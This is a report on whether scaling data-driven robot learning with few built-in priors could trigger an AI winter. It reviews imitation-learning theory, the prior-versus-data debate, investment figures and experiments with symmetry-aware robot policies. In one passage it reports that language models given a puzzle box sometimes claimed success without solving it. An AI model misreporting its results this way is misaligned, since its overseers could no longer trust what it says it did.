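# Would Scaling Robot Learning Without Built-in Priors Lead to an AI Winter?

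## The forecast and the ideas it rests on

An AI winter is a deep, years-long fall in funding and interest across the whole field of artificial intelligence. By most accounts there have been two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, and people in the field have been warning of a third for about a decade. One version of the warning starts with robots. Most machines in the current robotics boom run on models that learn to move from large collections of recorded examples, with little physics written in by engineers. Some roboticists expect this method to fall well short of what companies have promised, and funders to react badly.

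Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave nearly the whole argument in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A sentence is a one-dimensional string of words drawn from perhaps 20,000 common ones. A hand can move through space in 20 or more independent ways, and the number of possible motions grows exponentially with the number of these. Robots would therefore need far more examples than chatbots did, and those examples are not on the internet, because a useful one has to pair images with the control signals that moved the robot. Goldberg fears that if expectations then go unmet, the bubble bursts and "a lot of funding dries up".

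Laid out step by step, the forecast has five links:

1. A robot that learns with little prior knowledge of the physical world needs an enormous amount of data.
2. Nobody can collect that much.
3. Progress in robotics therefore slows.
4. Companies miss the promises they have made.
5. Investors and governments pull their money out of AI.

Any of these ideas could be wrong even if the others are right. Models might learn much of what they need from text and video, which would reduce the demand for robot data. Companies might pay for the data. Better hardware or algorithms might keep progress going when data runs short. There is good reason to expect missed promises, because the promises are so large. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, lists several: Elon Musk has suggested that Tesla's humanoid robot could go on public sale by the end of 2027, and Nvidia's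 Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability within the year.

The step from missed promises to a collapse across AI looks like the weakest. Goldberg's warning concerns robotics. For it to reach the rest of AI, people who fund chatbots and coding tools would have to lose heart over robots. The length of the chain matters as well: someone who gave each link an 80% chance, granted all those before it, would arrive at about 33% for the whole. (A winter could also come by some other road, with robots playing no part.)

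### How a robot learns to act

A robot controller takes in what the robot senses and puts out what the robot should do next. Researchers call a function that does this a policy. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats it as a conditional probability, which one can write as

p(aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, l)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t (camera images and the robot's joint readings), l is an optional instruction in words, such as "close the drawer", and the a's are the next k actions. The robot carries out some or all of these actions, takes a new observation and runs the function again.

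The usual way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning, which means copying. A person steers the robot remotely through a task, a practice known as teleoperation, while a computer records every image and every command. This yields a long list of pairs: what the robot saw, and what the person made it do. Training then adjusts the policy until its output comes close to the person's. *HyperVLA* (2025), a paper on making robot policies cheaper to run, gives the loss, the number that training drives down, as

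L = (âₜ − aₜ)²

where aₜ is the action in the demonstration and âₜ is the action the policy predicts from the same image and instruction. If the person moved the gripper 3 centimetres to the left and the policy would have moved it 5, the loss on that pair is 4. The formula has no term for gravity or friction, or even for whether the cup ended up on the shelf. Anything the policy captures about those matters has to come from the demonstrations or from some earlier training.

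Vision-language-action models differ from other robot models in their earlier training. Engineers take a large model already trained on images and text, mostly from the internet, and train it further on robot demonstrations. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the first such model, Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023. Over 17 months, human operators steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks in three test kitchens. Google used recordings of these tasks to train PaLM-E, a 12-billion-parameter model that could already describe pictures in English. The resulting model took in a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and put out a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated, sometimes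 dozens of times for one task. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photograph stood on the counter beside two others. The robot moved the can to the right photograph even though Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data, because the model had learned from the internet what she looks like.

That is a real gain, though of a particular kind. Recognising a face gives no help with how hard to squeeze the can.

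In classical control, engineers instead write the physics into an approximate model of the robot and its surroundings, including masses, shapes and surface friction. A computer then uses the model's equations to work out which commands will produce the motion they want. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018), a paper that grew out of two conference workshops, compares this approach with learning. Because physics is the same everywhere, a classical controller applies broadly, and it needs data only to measure quantities such as mass. But those measurements must be accurate and up to date, which is hard to manage once a robot starts touching things, so classical systems tend to be brittle. Learned controllers are robust within the range of their training data but unreliable outside it, and somebody has to collect that data.

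In 2018 the paper called physics models the predominant approach. By 2026, according to *World Model for Robot Learning*, the leading methods had shifted to end-to-end learning, in which one trained model handles everything from sensor input to action. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library designed around methods that improve with more data and computation, in contrast to hand-crafted pipelines. The old weakness remains, at least in part. According to *Media Monitor*, today's most advanced robots are still highly likely to fail at tasks outside their training data.

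### Priors, built in and learned

A prior is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions before it sees the data for a task. Priors reduce the number of examples a learner needs because they rule out some interpretations of those examples in advance. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* describes how much training a robot can need without them. A simulated robot arm took about 50 million steps of trial and error to learn to reach for a randomly placed target from raw camera pixels. The same training would have taken 53 days on a real arm running day and night. An engineer who knows the lengths of the arm's segments and the position of the target can compute the same reach with school geometry.

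Built-in priors are those engineers put in by design, such as a symmetry, a physics model or a hand-written controller. A model can also acquire priors from earlier training on other data, as RT-2 did with Taylor Swift's face, and these are called learned priors. The distinction matters for the forecast because a robot with very little built-in physics can still start its task with a lot of learned prior knowledge. An argument based on the premise that learners without priors need too much data may not apply to such a robot.

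Every working system has some priors. Without any, a learner would have no grounds for choosing among the countless functions that fit its demonstrations equally well. Even a plain neural network has an architecture, a loss function and a training procedure that people chose. RT-2 had more built in, because it output a target for the gripper and relied on the robot's own software to work out how the joints should move to reach it. "Without built-in priors" therefore means "with few built-in priors", and the dispute is over how much to build in.

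*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* argues for building in what engineers already understand, using the example of tracking a small drone in flight. Engineers have a good algorithm for this, the Bayes filter, which updates an estimate of the drone's position with each new measurement. A neural network with unlimited data would either rediscover the filter, in which case engineers might as well have used it from the start, or find something better, in which case they had misunderstood the problem and would want to know how. This argument is persuasive for drones but weaker where nobody has a good algorithm, which is the case for much of what people want from household robots. The paper proposes writing programs for the parts of a problem that engineers understand and using learning for the rest.

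Others are counting on data. The itcanthink newsletter essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* says, "Data, I think, is going to solve robotics. Eventually," and traces the present boom to cheaper ways of recording demonstrations. Goldberg holds that data will not be enough without what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics goes further and considers the premise that more training data is the answer "fundamentally flawed", according to *Media Monitor*. In the same summary, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods which succeeded for language do not work for robots. One can share his objection to current methods without wanting to return to hand-written physics.

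### What would count as a winter

There is no agreed threshold. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the bar at a fall of half or more in yearly global AI investment, and gives a 5% chance of one by 2030. Recent history suggests that size alone is a poor test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has these worldwide totals for corporate investment in AI, which include acquisitions and share offerings as well as venture capital:

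| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ billion | 33.8 | 53.7 | 79.6 | 103.3 | 221.9 | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 | 581.7 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the total fell by 44%, close to the forum post's threshold, even though ChatGPT made AI widely known during that period. More than half of the drop came from mergers and acquisitions, while private investment fell by only 28%. By 2025 the total was 61% above its previous peak.

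This report uses a stricter test, which is its own and not an established definition. Yearly worldwide investment in AI must fall below half of its previous peak, after inflation, and stay there for at least three years. The fall must also be broad enough that investment has still halved when any one branch of AI, including robotics, is left out. If 2025 is the peak, the threshold is about $291 billion, more than the world invested in AI in any earlier year except 2021. A winter could therefore begin with more money going into AI than in 2024. Such a cut would still hurt companies that had hired and built for 2025 levels of investment.

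These figures leave out most government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state funds alone put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Governments were responsible for much of the cut in AI funding in the 1970s, so anyone applying the test should look at public budgets too.

A similar fall confined to one branch is a sector slump. People call both a "winter", which causes a lot of confusion. Huxiu's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026) reported that the co-founder of a Chinese robotics company told an industry forum in October 2026 that a cold winter was coming. The co-founder was referring to investment in robot companies.

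### Earlier forecasts and what followed

People have worried that robot learning could end in a bust since at least 2016. In June of that year, the conference Robotics: Science and Systems held a workshop called "Are the Sceptics Right?" McCormac (2016), a doctoral student who attended, reports in *Overview* that some participants feared another boom before a bust. Pieter Abbeel, a leading researcher in robot learning, answered that a bust was much less likely this time because large companies already used deep learning to earn revenue. He gave the example of Google's system for targeting advertisements. When Abbeel asked who counted themselves as sceptics, between 5 and 10 of the 150 to 200 people there raised a hand. Even so, the prevailing view was that roboticists should supply priors and let deep learning do the rest.

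Investment in AI more than doubled in the next two years, and Abbeel's reply has held up well. But Abbeel said little about robots. Advertising revenue is a reason to keep funding AI in general even if robot learning fails, but it doesn't protect a company that sells robots.

In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, explicitly forecast an AI winter. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, a blog post that VentureBeat (2018) reprinted, argued that deep learning did not scale. Image classifiers had stopped improving much at around 100 times the computation of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom. More computation would help little without at least ten times the data, and only simulated games could supply that much. Piekniewski expected problems to appear first in self-driving cars, where the camera input contains a great deal of information but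 the correct output is only a few numbers, so a network easily learns accidental patterns. People now apply much the same reasoning to robots. Piekniewski called a winter "almost certain" at some point but gave no date. Five months later Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter*, a follow-up post, added that hype lags behind events and that the bubble would take a while to deflate.

Yearly investment in AI instead grew more than fourfold between 2018 and 2021, and the dip that followed was too short to count as a winter. The claim about data failed first in language, where the internet provided enough. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor and, as Lee recounts, generalised far better. In *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*, published by Mind Matters in December 2019, software architect Brendan Dixon took a sober mood at that year's main AI conference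 as a sign that an earlier winter forecast was coming true, but investment more than doubled the following year.

Piekniewski's forecast was more accurate about self-driving cars. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot and a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, publishes a yearly scorecard of technology predictions. In the edition of 1 January 2024, Brooks (2024) counted 17 past deadlines by which companies had said they would have self-driving cars, and judged that they had met none of them. General Motors was by then cutting its spending on Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. Companies had missed many deadlines in one branch of AI and some of the money had left that branch, but the field as a whole had not entered a winter.

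The same post ended with its own winter forecast. Brooks wrote that another AI winter, and perhaps one for the whole technology industry, might be just around the corner, and told readers to "Get your thick coats now." Hiltzik (2024), in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, reported the warning in the Los Angeles Times. Brooks has technical objections to the way companies train robots, but based this forecast mainly on having watched AI go through hype and disappointment several times. Investment rose by 26% in 2024 and by 130% in 2025, but the forecast can't be scored as strictly wrong because Brooks wrote only that a winter "may" come. Piekniewski's can't be either, because it gave no date. Brooks has since told an interviewer, in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, to expect "a big hype" and then "a trough of disappointment". The 2024 post also predicted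 that humanoid robots would play no significant role for at least another 25 years, and most of that period remains.

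## Why a learner needs priors, and where they can come from

The forecast begins with the claim that a robot learning with little prior knowledge needs an enormous amount of data. A stronger claim has been proved, that there is no reason to expect a learner with no assumptions to do better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen, however many others it has studied. The proof doesn't specify where the assumptions should come from.

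### No free lunch

The proof is the no-free-lunch theorem. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (David Wolpert, 1996) compares learning algorithms by their error on cases outside the training data. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, all algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the previous mornings alone, whether today's will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last, so on average it is wrong half the time. All 128 possible rules, including "predict the same as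 yesterday" and "predict the opposite of yesterday", produce the same tally, because whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the histories that are still possible.

The theorem gives every conceivable world the same weight, and in nearly all of them the past is unrelated to the future. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that this equal weighting is a tool for proving results, not a belief about the real world. In practice, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems people give it.

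Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue against the view that the theorem forces engineers to tailor a learner to each problem. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. Very few strings can be compressed much this way. At most 1 in 512 has a program shorter than itself by ten bits or more. Real datasets, however, can be compressed a great deal, and neural networks favour simple patterns. The researchers fed tables of airline delays and advertising clicks to convolutional networks, which were designed for images, and proved that the networks would generalise to new rows. Even language models with random, untrained weights preferred simple number sequences. So a general preference for simplicity can help with many different problems, and engineers can get it without knowing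 about each one.

This doesn't refute the theorem. Wolpert objects that earlier attempts of this kind just assume a particular prior. That is true, but the assumption may be a good one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the valid lesson is that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have some bias. This doesn't imply that a person has to write the bias in.

Goldblum and colleagues consider new examples from the same source as the training data and explicitly set aside models that fail on examples from elsewhere. This gap matters a lot for robots, because a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen is closer to the case they set aside.

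### How much data a prior saves

The same paper includes a standard formula that puts priors and data on one scale. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

Here h is the solution the learner chooses, R̂(h) is its error rate on the n training examples, and R(h) is its error rate on new examples from the same source. P(h) is the probability the prior assigned to h before training. The higher P(h) is, the fewer examples the learner needs.

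Suppose P(h) is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, as it would be if it took 1,000 bits to pick out the solution. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the error on new examples is at most 5 percentage points worse than in training, the learner needs about 139,000 examples. With a better prior, under which 100 bits are enough, it needs about 14,500. (Real systems often get by with fewer, since the formula is a guarantee and has to cover bad luck.)

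The formula requires only that someone fix the prior before looking at the training data. An engineer can write it down, or it can come from earlier training on different data, and the saving is the same either way.

A symmetry is probably the simplest built-in prior for a robot. Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table and the robot has to pick up a mug by its handle. If someone turns the mug by 45 degrees, the correct grasp turns by 45 degrees too. A policy π has this property if

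π(g·o) = g·π(o)

for every rotation g and every observation o, so that rotating the scene rotates the answer. Engineers can design a network for which this holds whatever the training data. Such a policy can learn from mugs that all point the same way and then handle the rest. A network without the property has nothing to connect a mug pointing north with one pointing north-east, and must see both. If people record 50 demonstrations for each of eight orientations, that makes 400, against 50 for the symmetric policy.

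The proportion of data saved doesn't grow as the task gets harder. If a spoon is added beside the mug, also in any of eight orientations, there are 64 combinations. Rotating the whole scene links these in groups of eight, so the symmetric policy now has eight cases to learn. It still needs only an eighth of the data, but each new object with eight orientations multiplies the number of cases by eight.

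The assumption can also be slightly wrong. A robot arm stands on one side of the table and reaches some places more easily than others, so a turned mug may need a different grasp. If the network cannot represent that difference, more data won't help. A less strict option is to train on rotated copies of the recorded images and motions, which leaves the network some freedom to learn exceptions.

Besides symmetry, Peters suggests physical principles, modular controllers and the division of long tasks into stages as priors in *Inductive Biases for Robot Reinforcement Learning*. Peters argues that such priors can "drastically reduce sample complexity", meaning the number of examples a robot needs.

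### When small errors add up

The formula above assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A robot breaks this assumption as soon as it moves, because its actions determine what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the consequences for behaviour cloning in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability e in situations that appear in the demonstrations, and the task takes T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Te. But a single mistake can put the robot in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, such as with the gripper a few centimetres off and a glass in the way. The policy has no examples of what to do there, so it may go wrong at every remaining step. Because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T wrong actions,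 the expected number of mistakes can grow as T²e.

With e = 0.001 and T = 500, the robot would make 0.5 mistakes on average if mistakes didn't affect later steps. The bound is 250, or half the task. The robot reaches this worst case only if its mistakes come right at the start. For example, a 50% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance on the others gives an average error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the robot never recovers, it completes the task without error 61% of the time and averages about 107 wrong steps, still more than 200 times the 0.5 expected when mistakes don't affect later steps.

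Demonstrations of how to recover change the result. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger. The learner runs its own policy, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these corrections to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. The extra loss then grows as uTe, where e is now the error rate in the situations the learner meets, and u is the most loss that one mistake could add if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert would need five steps to recover, the 250 becomes 2.5. However, some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone, and for those u can be as large as T.

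A low-level feedback controller can also keep small errors from compounding, which makes it a very useful built-in prior. If the controller halves any deviation at each step while the policy adds a new error of up to 1 millimetre, the total deviation never exceeds 2 millimetres. If deviations instead grow by 1% per step, a single 1-millimetre error reaches about 14 centimetres after 500 steps.

More recent theory is divided on how bad the problem is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that error can grow linearly with the task's length, rather than with its square, if training scores a policy by the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. This requires, among other things, a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation and a learner capable of representing what the demonstrator does. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation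 Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, which most robots have, errors can grow exponentially for a wide class of learning algorithms. Longer demonstrations do not help. This is also a worst-case result, and in one of the experiments by Foster and colleagues, which used a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks.

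*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the exponential result as a reason to change something other than the learning algorithm. One of its remedies, already standard, is action chunking, in which the policy outputs its next k actions at once. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) examined why this helps even though the policy carries out several actions without using new observations. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they found that the camera observation from about ten steps earlier best predicted a demonstrator's action, presumably because people take time to react. A policy that chose one action at a time from such a delayed observation did as well as one that used chunks. Acting on older observations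 also reduced compounding error. In other settings, chunking had a further advantage because it worked like an ensemble of policies with different delays.

Compounding error is a serious objection to the plainest form of behaviour cloning, but Lazzati and colleagues note that nearly every large robot policy now predicts actions in chunks. Compounding error is a weaker argument for building in physics, because although low-level controllers help, so do corrective data and chunking, and neither of those encodes mass or friction.

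### The case for innate structure

Cognitive scientists arrived at priors by studying people. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues compared DeepMind's game-playing network DQN with a professional human player on the Atari game Frostbite. The network scored less than a tenth as much as the person, even though it trained on about 924 hours of play and the person had about two hours of practice. Later versions came close to the human score, but also after far more practice than the person had.

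Lake and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what they call start-up software. Infants grasp very early that objects persist when out of sight, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. They also understand that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues take no position on whether children are born with this knowledge or learn it in their first months. Their point is that people already have it when they start learning a game. By that standard, a robot could also get its start-up software from earlier training.

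The psychologist Gary Marcus wants learning systems to have more built-in structure. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he listed ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality, places and paths. He also disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero, its chess and Go program, had learned from a blank slate. This was a fair correction, since programmers had given it the rules of each game and a method for searching through future moves. But the search method was general, and the programmers hadn't specified what makes a position strong. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, kept the search but learned to predict the consequences of moves without being given the rules, so some of the built-in structure Marcus pointed to turned out to be dispensable.

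Oliver Brock, a roboticist at the Technical University of Berlin, makes a case specific to robots. McCormac reports that at a 2016 workshop on deep learning in robotics, Brock compared the field to alchemy because everyone had private tricks for designing networks, and called himself a "proud alchemist". He wanted robotics to find its periodic table. Science of Intelligence's *Robotics and AI Will Never Feel the Same Again*, an account of a more recent lecture by Brock, describes what he thinks might go in it. AI systems do well in "small worlds" with fixed rules, such as games and benchmarks, but robots must act in a "large world" that keeps changing and that they see only partly. When Brock's research cluster gave language models a mechanical puzzle box to open, the models often repeated actions, ignored feedback or reported success without having solved anything.

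The lecture offers three ways to make a large world more manageable. A robot can represent how its arm and a drawer move together, so that it keeps opening the drawer while someone pushes it about. It can move its camera to make depth easier to judge. It can also have soft rubber fingers, which mould to an object and make up for small errors in where the robot thinks the object is. The softness of the fingers acts as a prior that needs no training data.

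All three seem sensible, but it is hard to tell how much the puzzle-box result counts against current robot learning, because the account omits the models' names and success rates. A language model connected to a robot is also quite different from a policy trained on robot demonstrations.

Other roboticists agree with Brock, though not always for the same reason. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Aude Billard warns that real-world data is scarce, that tasks vary without limit, and that scaling data blindly could produce brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling worries about safety: "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't." Her concern would apply even if data were plentiful, so it supports building in structure without implying that learning will stall if we don't.

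### Hand-built front ends and the bitter lesson

People who are counting on data usually point to speech recognition, image labelling and language, where end-to-end learning overtook systems built on human expertise. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), drew a general lesson from chess, Go, speech and vision in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (March 2019). He argued that building in what researchers know about a problem helps for a while, but that general methods win in the end because they can use more computation as it gets cheaper. In his view, built-in knowledge then becomes a hindrance, because it complicates a method and makes it harder to scale.

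Six days later Rodney Brooks answered with "A Better Lesson". He argued that image labelling was not really end-to-end learning, because people had designed the network around the structure of images. People were also still involved in the training, since companies employed thousands of them to prepare the data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks extends the argument to speech and language. He maintains that for images, speech and language, engineers first built a front end that turned raw signals into something a network could learn from.

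Before any learning starts, speech software typically samples the microphone signal 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that carry consonants, cuts the result into frames of about 25 milliseconds, and measures the strength of each frequency band. Much of this method comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a signal a listener needs. For images, a convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the picture, so it recognises a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima based that design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For language, a program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3).

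Brooks's argument is strong for speech but much weaker for language, because by his own account software learns both the tokens and their numbers from text. Engineers mainly supplied the idea of doing it that way and the general design of the network.

A later experiment shows roughly how much convolution's built-in knowledge helped with images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) replaced convolution with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which has very little knowledge of images built in. After training on about 1.3 million pictures, the transformer did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million, it matched or beat the best of them. Convolution had substituted for a very large amount of training data, and researchers could do without it once they had that data.

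This favours Sutton, but it also shows why his lesson is hard to apply to robots. Those 300 million pictures already existed. In chess and Go, a computer can turn extra processing power into extra data by playing against itself. Better chips speed up a simulated robot arm but not a real one, and engineers have to write the physics into the simulator. A policy that learns in simulation therefore still gets a built-in prior through its training data, along with the simulator's mistakes.

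### Priors learned from other data

Robots can also start with learned priors, as Google's RT-2 did. In the formula, pretraining raises the probability of good solutions before training on any robot demonstrations.

Video looks like the most promising source of physical knowledge. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, point out that video shows how objects move and how people do household chores, and that there is far more of it than robot data. But video leaves out the commands that produced each movement, the forces involved and the body's sense of its own position. The people in the videos also have different bodies from the robots meant to learn from them. Brooks likewise objects that video leaves out touch.

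Robots need priors, but it does not follow that engineers must build them in. The no-free-lunch theorem does not specify where priors come from, and Lake and colleagues leave the question open. The forecast's opening premise is therefore true of robots that start with no priors, but the leading robots start with some.

The internet has little data on contact and force, so engineers' knowledge may be the easiest prior to obtain until someone records the missing data. Robot makers can also combine that knowledge with learning from data. McCarthy and colleagues, who favour scaling, describe more structured methods as complementary and note that these could collect data to train large models. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* suggests using physics models to generate training data, or designing networks around known physics.

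Timing also matters more here than it did for Sutton, whose lesson is about the long run. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short run, and whether funding collapses depends on what robots can do in the next few years, while investors are still waiting for the products they were promised. Companies that followed his advice could run out of money first, even if he is eventually right about robots.

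## What built-in structure has gained in experiments

*Equivariant diffusion policy for sample-efficient robotic manipulation* (Wang, Hart and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy with rotation and translation built in on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, including stacking blocks and preparing coffee. With 100 demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded 76.5% of the time on average, while the best ordinary policy reached 71.4% with 1,000. Other experiments have found smaller gains or none.

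### How engineers build a symmetry into a network

Policies that respect a symmetry in this way are called equivariant. Wang and colleagues built theirs on Diffusion Policy (2023), a widely used form of behaviour cloning. During training, a computer adds random noise to the demonstrated motions, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy motion and the observation. To act, the robot starts with a random motion and removes the predicted noise over several steps, which leaves a motion like the demonstrator's. If demonstrators sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, such a policy can do either, whereas a policy trained to predict the motion directly with squared error tends to average the two and hit the obstacle.

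One way to make any network f respect eight rotations is to average it over them:

F(o) = ⅛ Σ g·f(g⁻¹·o)

The sum runs over eight rotations g, in 45-degree steps from 0 to 315 degrees. For each one, the computer turns the observation o back by that angle, runs the network, and turns the output forward by the same angle. Rotating the whole scene by 45 degrees gives the same eight results in a different order, each turned by 45 degrees, so the average also turns by 45 degrees, even if the network is untrained.

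Wang and colleagues use an average of this kind in the part of the network that predicts noise. In the part that processes the observation, each feature has eight components, one per angle, and every layer treats the eight alike, so rotating the scene by 45 degrees only moves each component along by one place. The random starting motion has no preferred direction, so the whole policy has the same symmetry. To handle translation, the network uses the positions of points relative to one another, and the policy expresses its motions relative to the gripper, so moving everything 10 centimetres to the right makes no difference.

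### Results with few demonstrations

The average success rates over the twelve simulated tasks, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Input | 100 demonstrations | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 3D points | 76.5 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Equivariant | Camera images | 53.7 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| Diffusion Policy | Camera images | 42.0 | 57.8 | 71.4 |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 3D points | 23.9 | 35.1 | 56.8 |

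Each figure uses the best of 50 evaluations made during training, which flatters all four policies.

Comparing the first row with the third overstates what symmetry contributed, because the equivariant policy also had 3D input. When both policies used camera images, its advantage at 100 demonstrations was 11.7 percentage points instead of 34.5. That comparison may understate symmetry's contribution, because the camera viewed the table at an angle, and rotating its image is not quite the same as rotating the scene. Wang and colleagues also removed everything that enforced rotation symmetry from the 3D version, which left something close to 3D Diffusion Policy with translation symmetry added. Success at 100 demonstrations fell from 76.5% to 37.2%. Removing only the translation symmetry lowered it to 59.0%. Symmetry probably accounts for most of the gain.

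The gap was even wider on a real arm. Wang and colleagues recorded between 20 and 60 demonstrations for each of six tasks and compared the equivariant policy with an ordinary one of about the same size that received the same 3D input. Over 120 trials, the equivariant policy succeeded 108 times and the ordinary one 22 times. In the longest task, baking a bagel, they succeeded 16 times and twice, respectively, in 20 trials each. The researchers also trained the equivariant policy with the oven in three poses and tested it with the oven in eight new ones. It succeeded in all but one, where the arm could not reach far enough.

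These tests mostly varied the positions and orientations of objects, the variation the symmetry covers, so they give little reason to expect the symmetry to improve results with an unfamiliar oven.

Later work extended the idea to other symmetries and robots. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025) covers rotations in all three dimensions, and its tests included tables tilted by up to 30 degrees. A successor, *Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026), raised average success by about 3% and ran seven times faster. The speed may matter more, because equivariant networks take a lot of computation to run.

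In *EquivDP3*, Syarubany and Yoo (2026) tried a similar approach on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 43 joints, in two tasks that combined walking with handling objects. They changed only the part of the policy that processes 3D points. With 5 to 10 demonstrations, the version with built-in symmetry succeeded 67.1% of the time, against 38.2% to 52.4% for four versions without it. One of those four was trained on rotated copies of the data, so with this few demonstrations, data augmentation did not match built-in symmetry.

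### What happens as data and computation grow

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the 3D version's advantage shrank from 34.5 points with 100 demonstrations to 10.9 with 1,000. In a variant where the policy specified each motion relative to the gripper's current pose, an equivariant policy led the best ordinary one by 15.5 points with 100 demonstrations but trailed it by 0.1 with 1,000. The gap should narrow somewhat anyway, because a policy that already succeeds 80% of the time has less room to improve.

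Syarubany and Yoo found that with 50 to 100 demonstrations, all five versions succeeded between 74.3% and 85.2% of the time, in no meaningful order. This doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary networks had learned the symmetry from data. They also ran the pick-and-place task without the 3D points, so that the robot had only information about its own body. With 5 demonstrations, this blind policy succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 60% for the equivariant one. With 100, it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 96%. By then the task was so easy that vision hardly mattered, so its results can't show which way of processing vision is better.

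A cleaner test comes from outside robot control. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how three to ten rigid objects would move and collide. Each network received two snapshots taken a moment apart and had to predict the next position of every corner of every object. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one that had the symmetries of rotation, reflection and translation built in.

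When data was scarce, the equivariant transformer did much better than an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer caught up when trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the data, provided it went through the data thousands of times. So engineers could get the same data efficiency by putting the symmetry into the data instead of the network, but this takes more computation.

With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the error of the ordinary one at every level of computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. On the fitted scaling law, the ordinary model's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.268), where C is the amount of computation, so halving its error would take about 2^(1/0.268), or 13, times as much computation. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations. In practice, two models with the same count could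 differ tenfold in training time, partly because the software for equivariant networks was less efficient, and that could cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage. Their largest training run also used about a millionth of the computation of the largest language models at the time.

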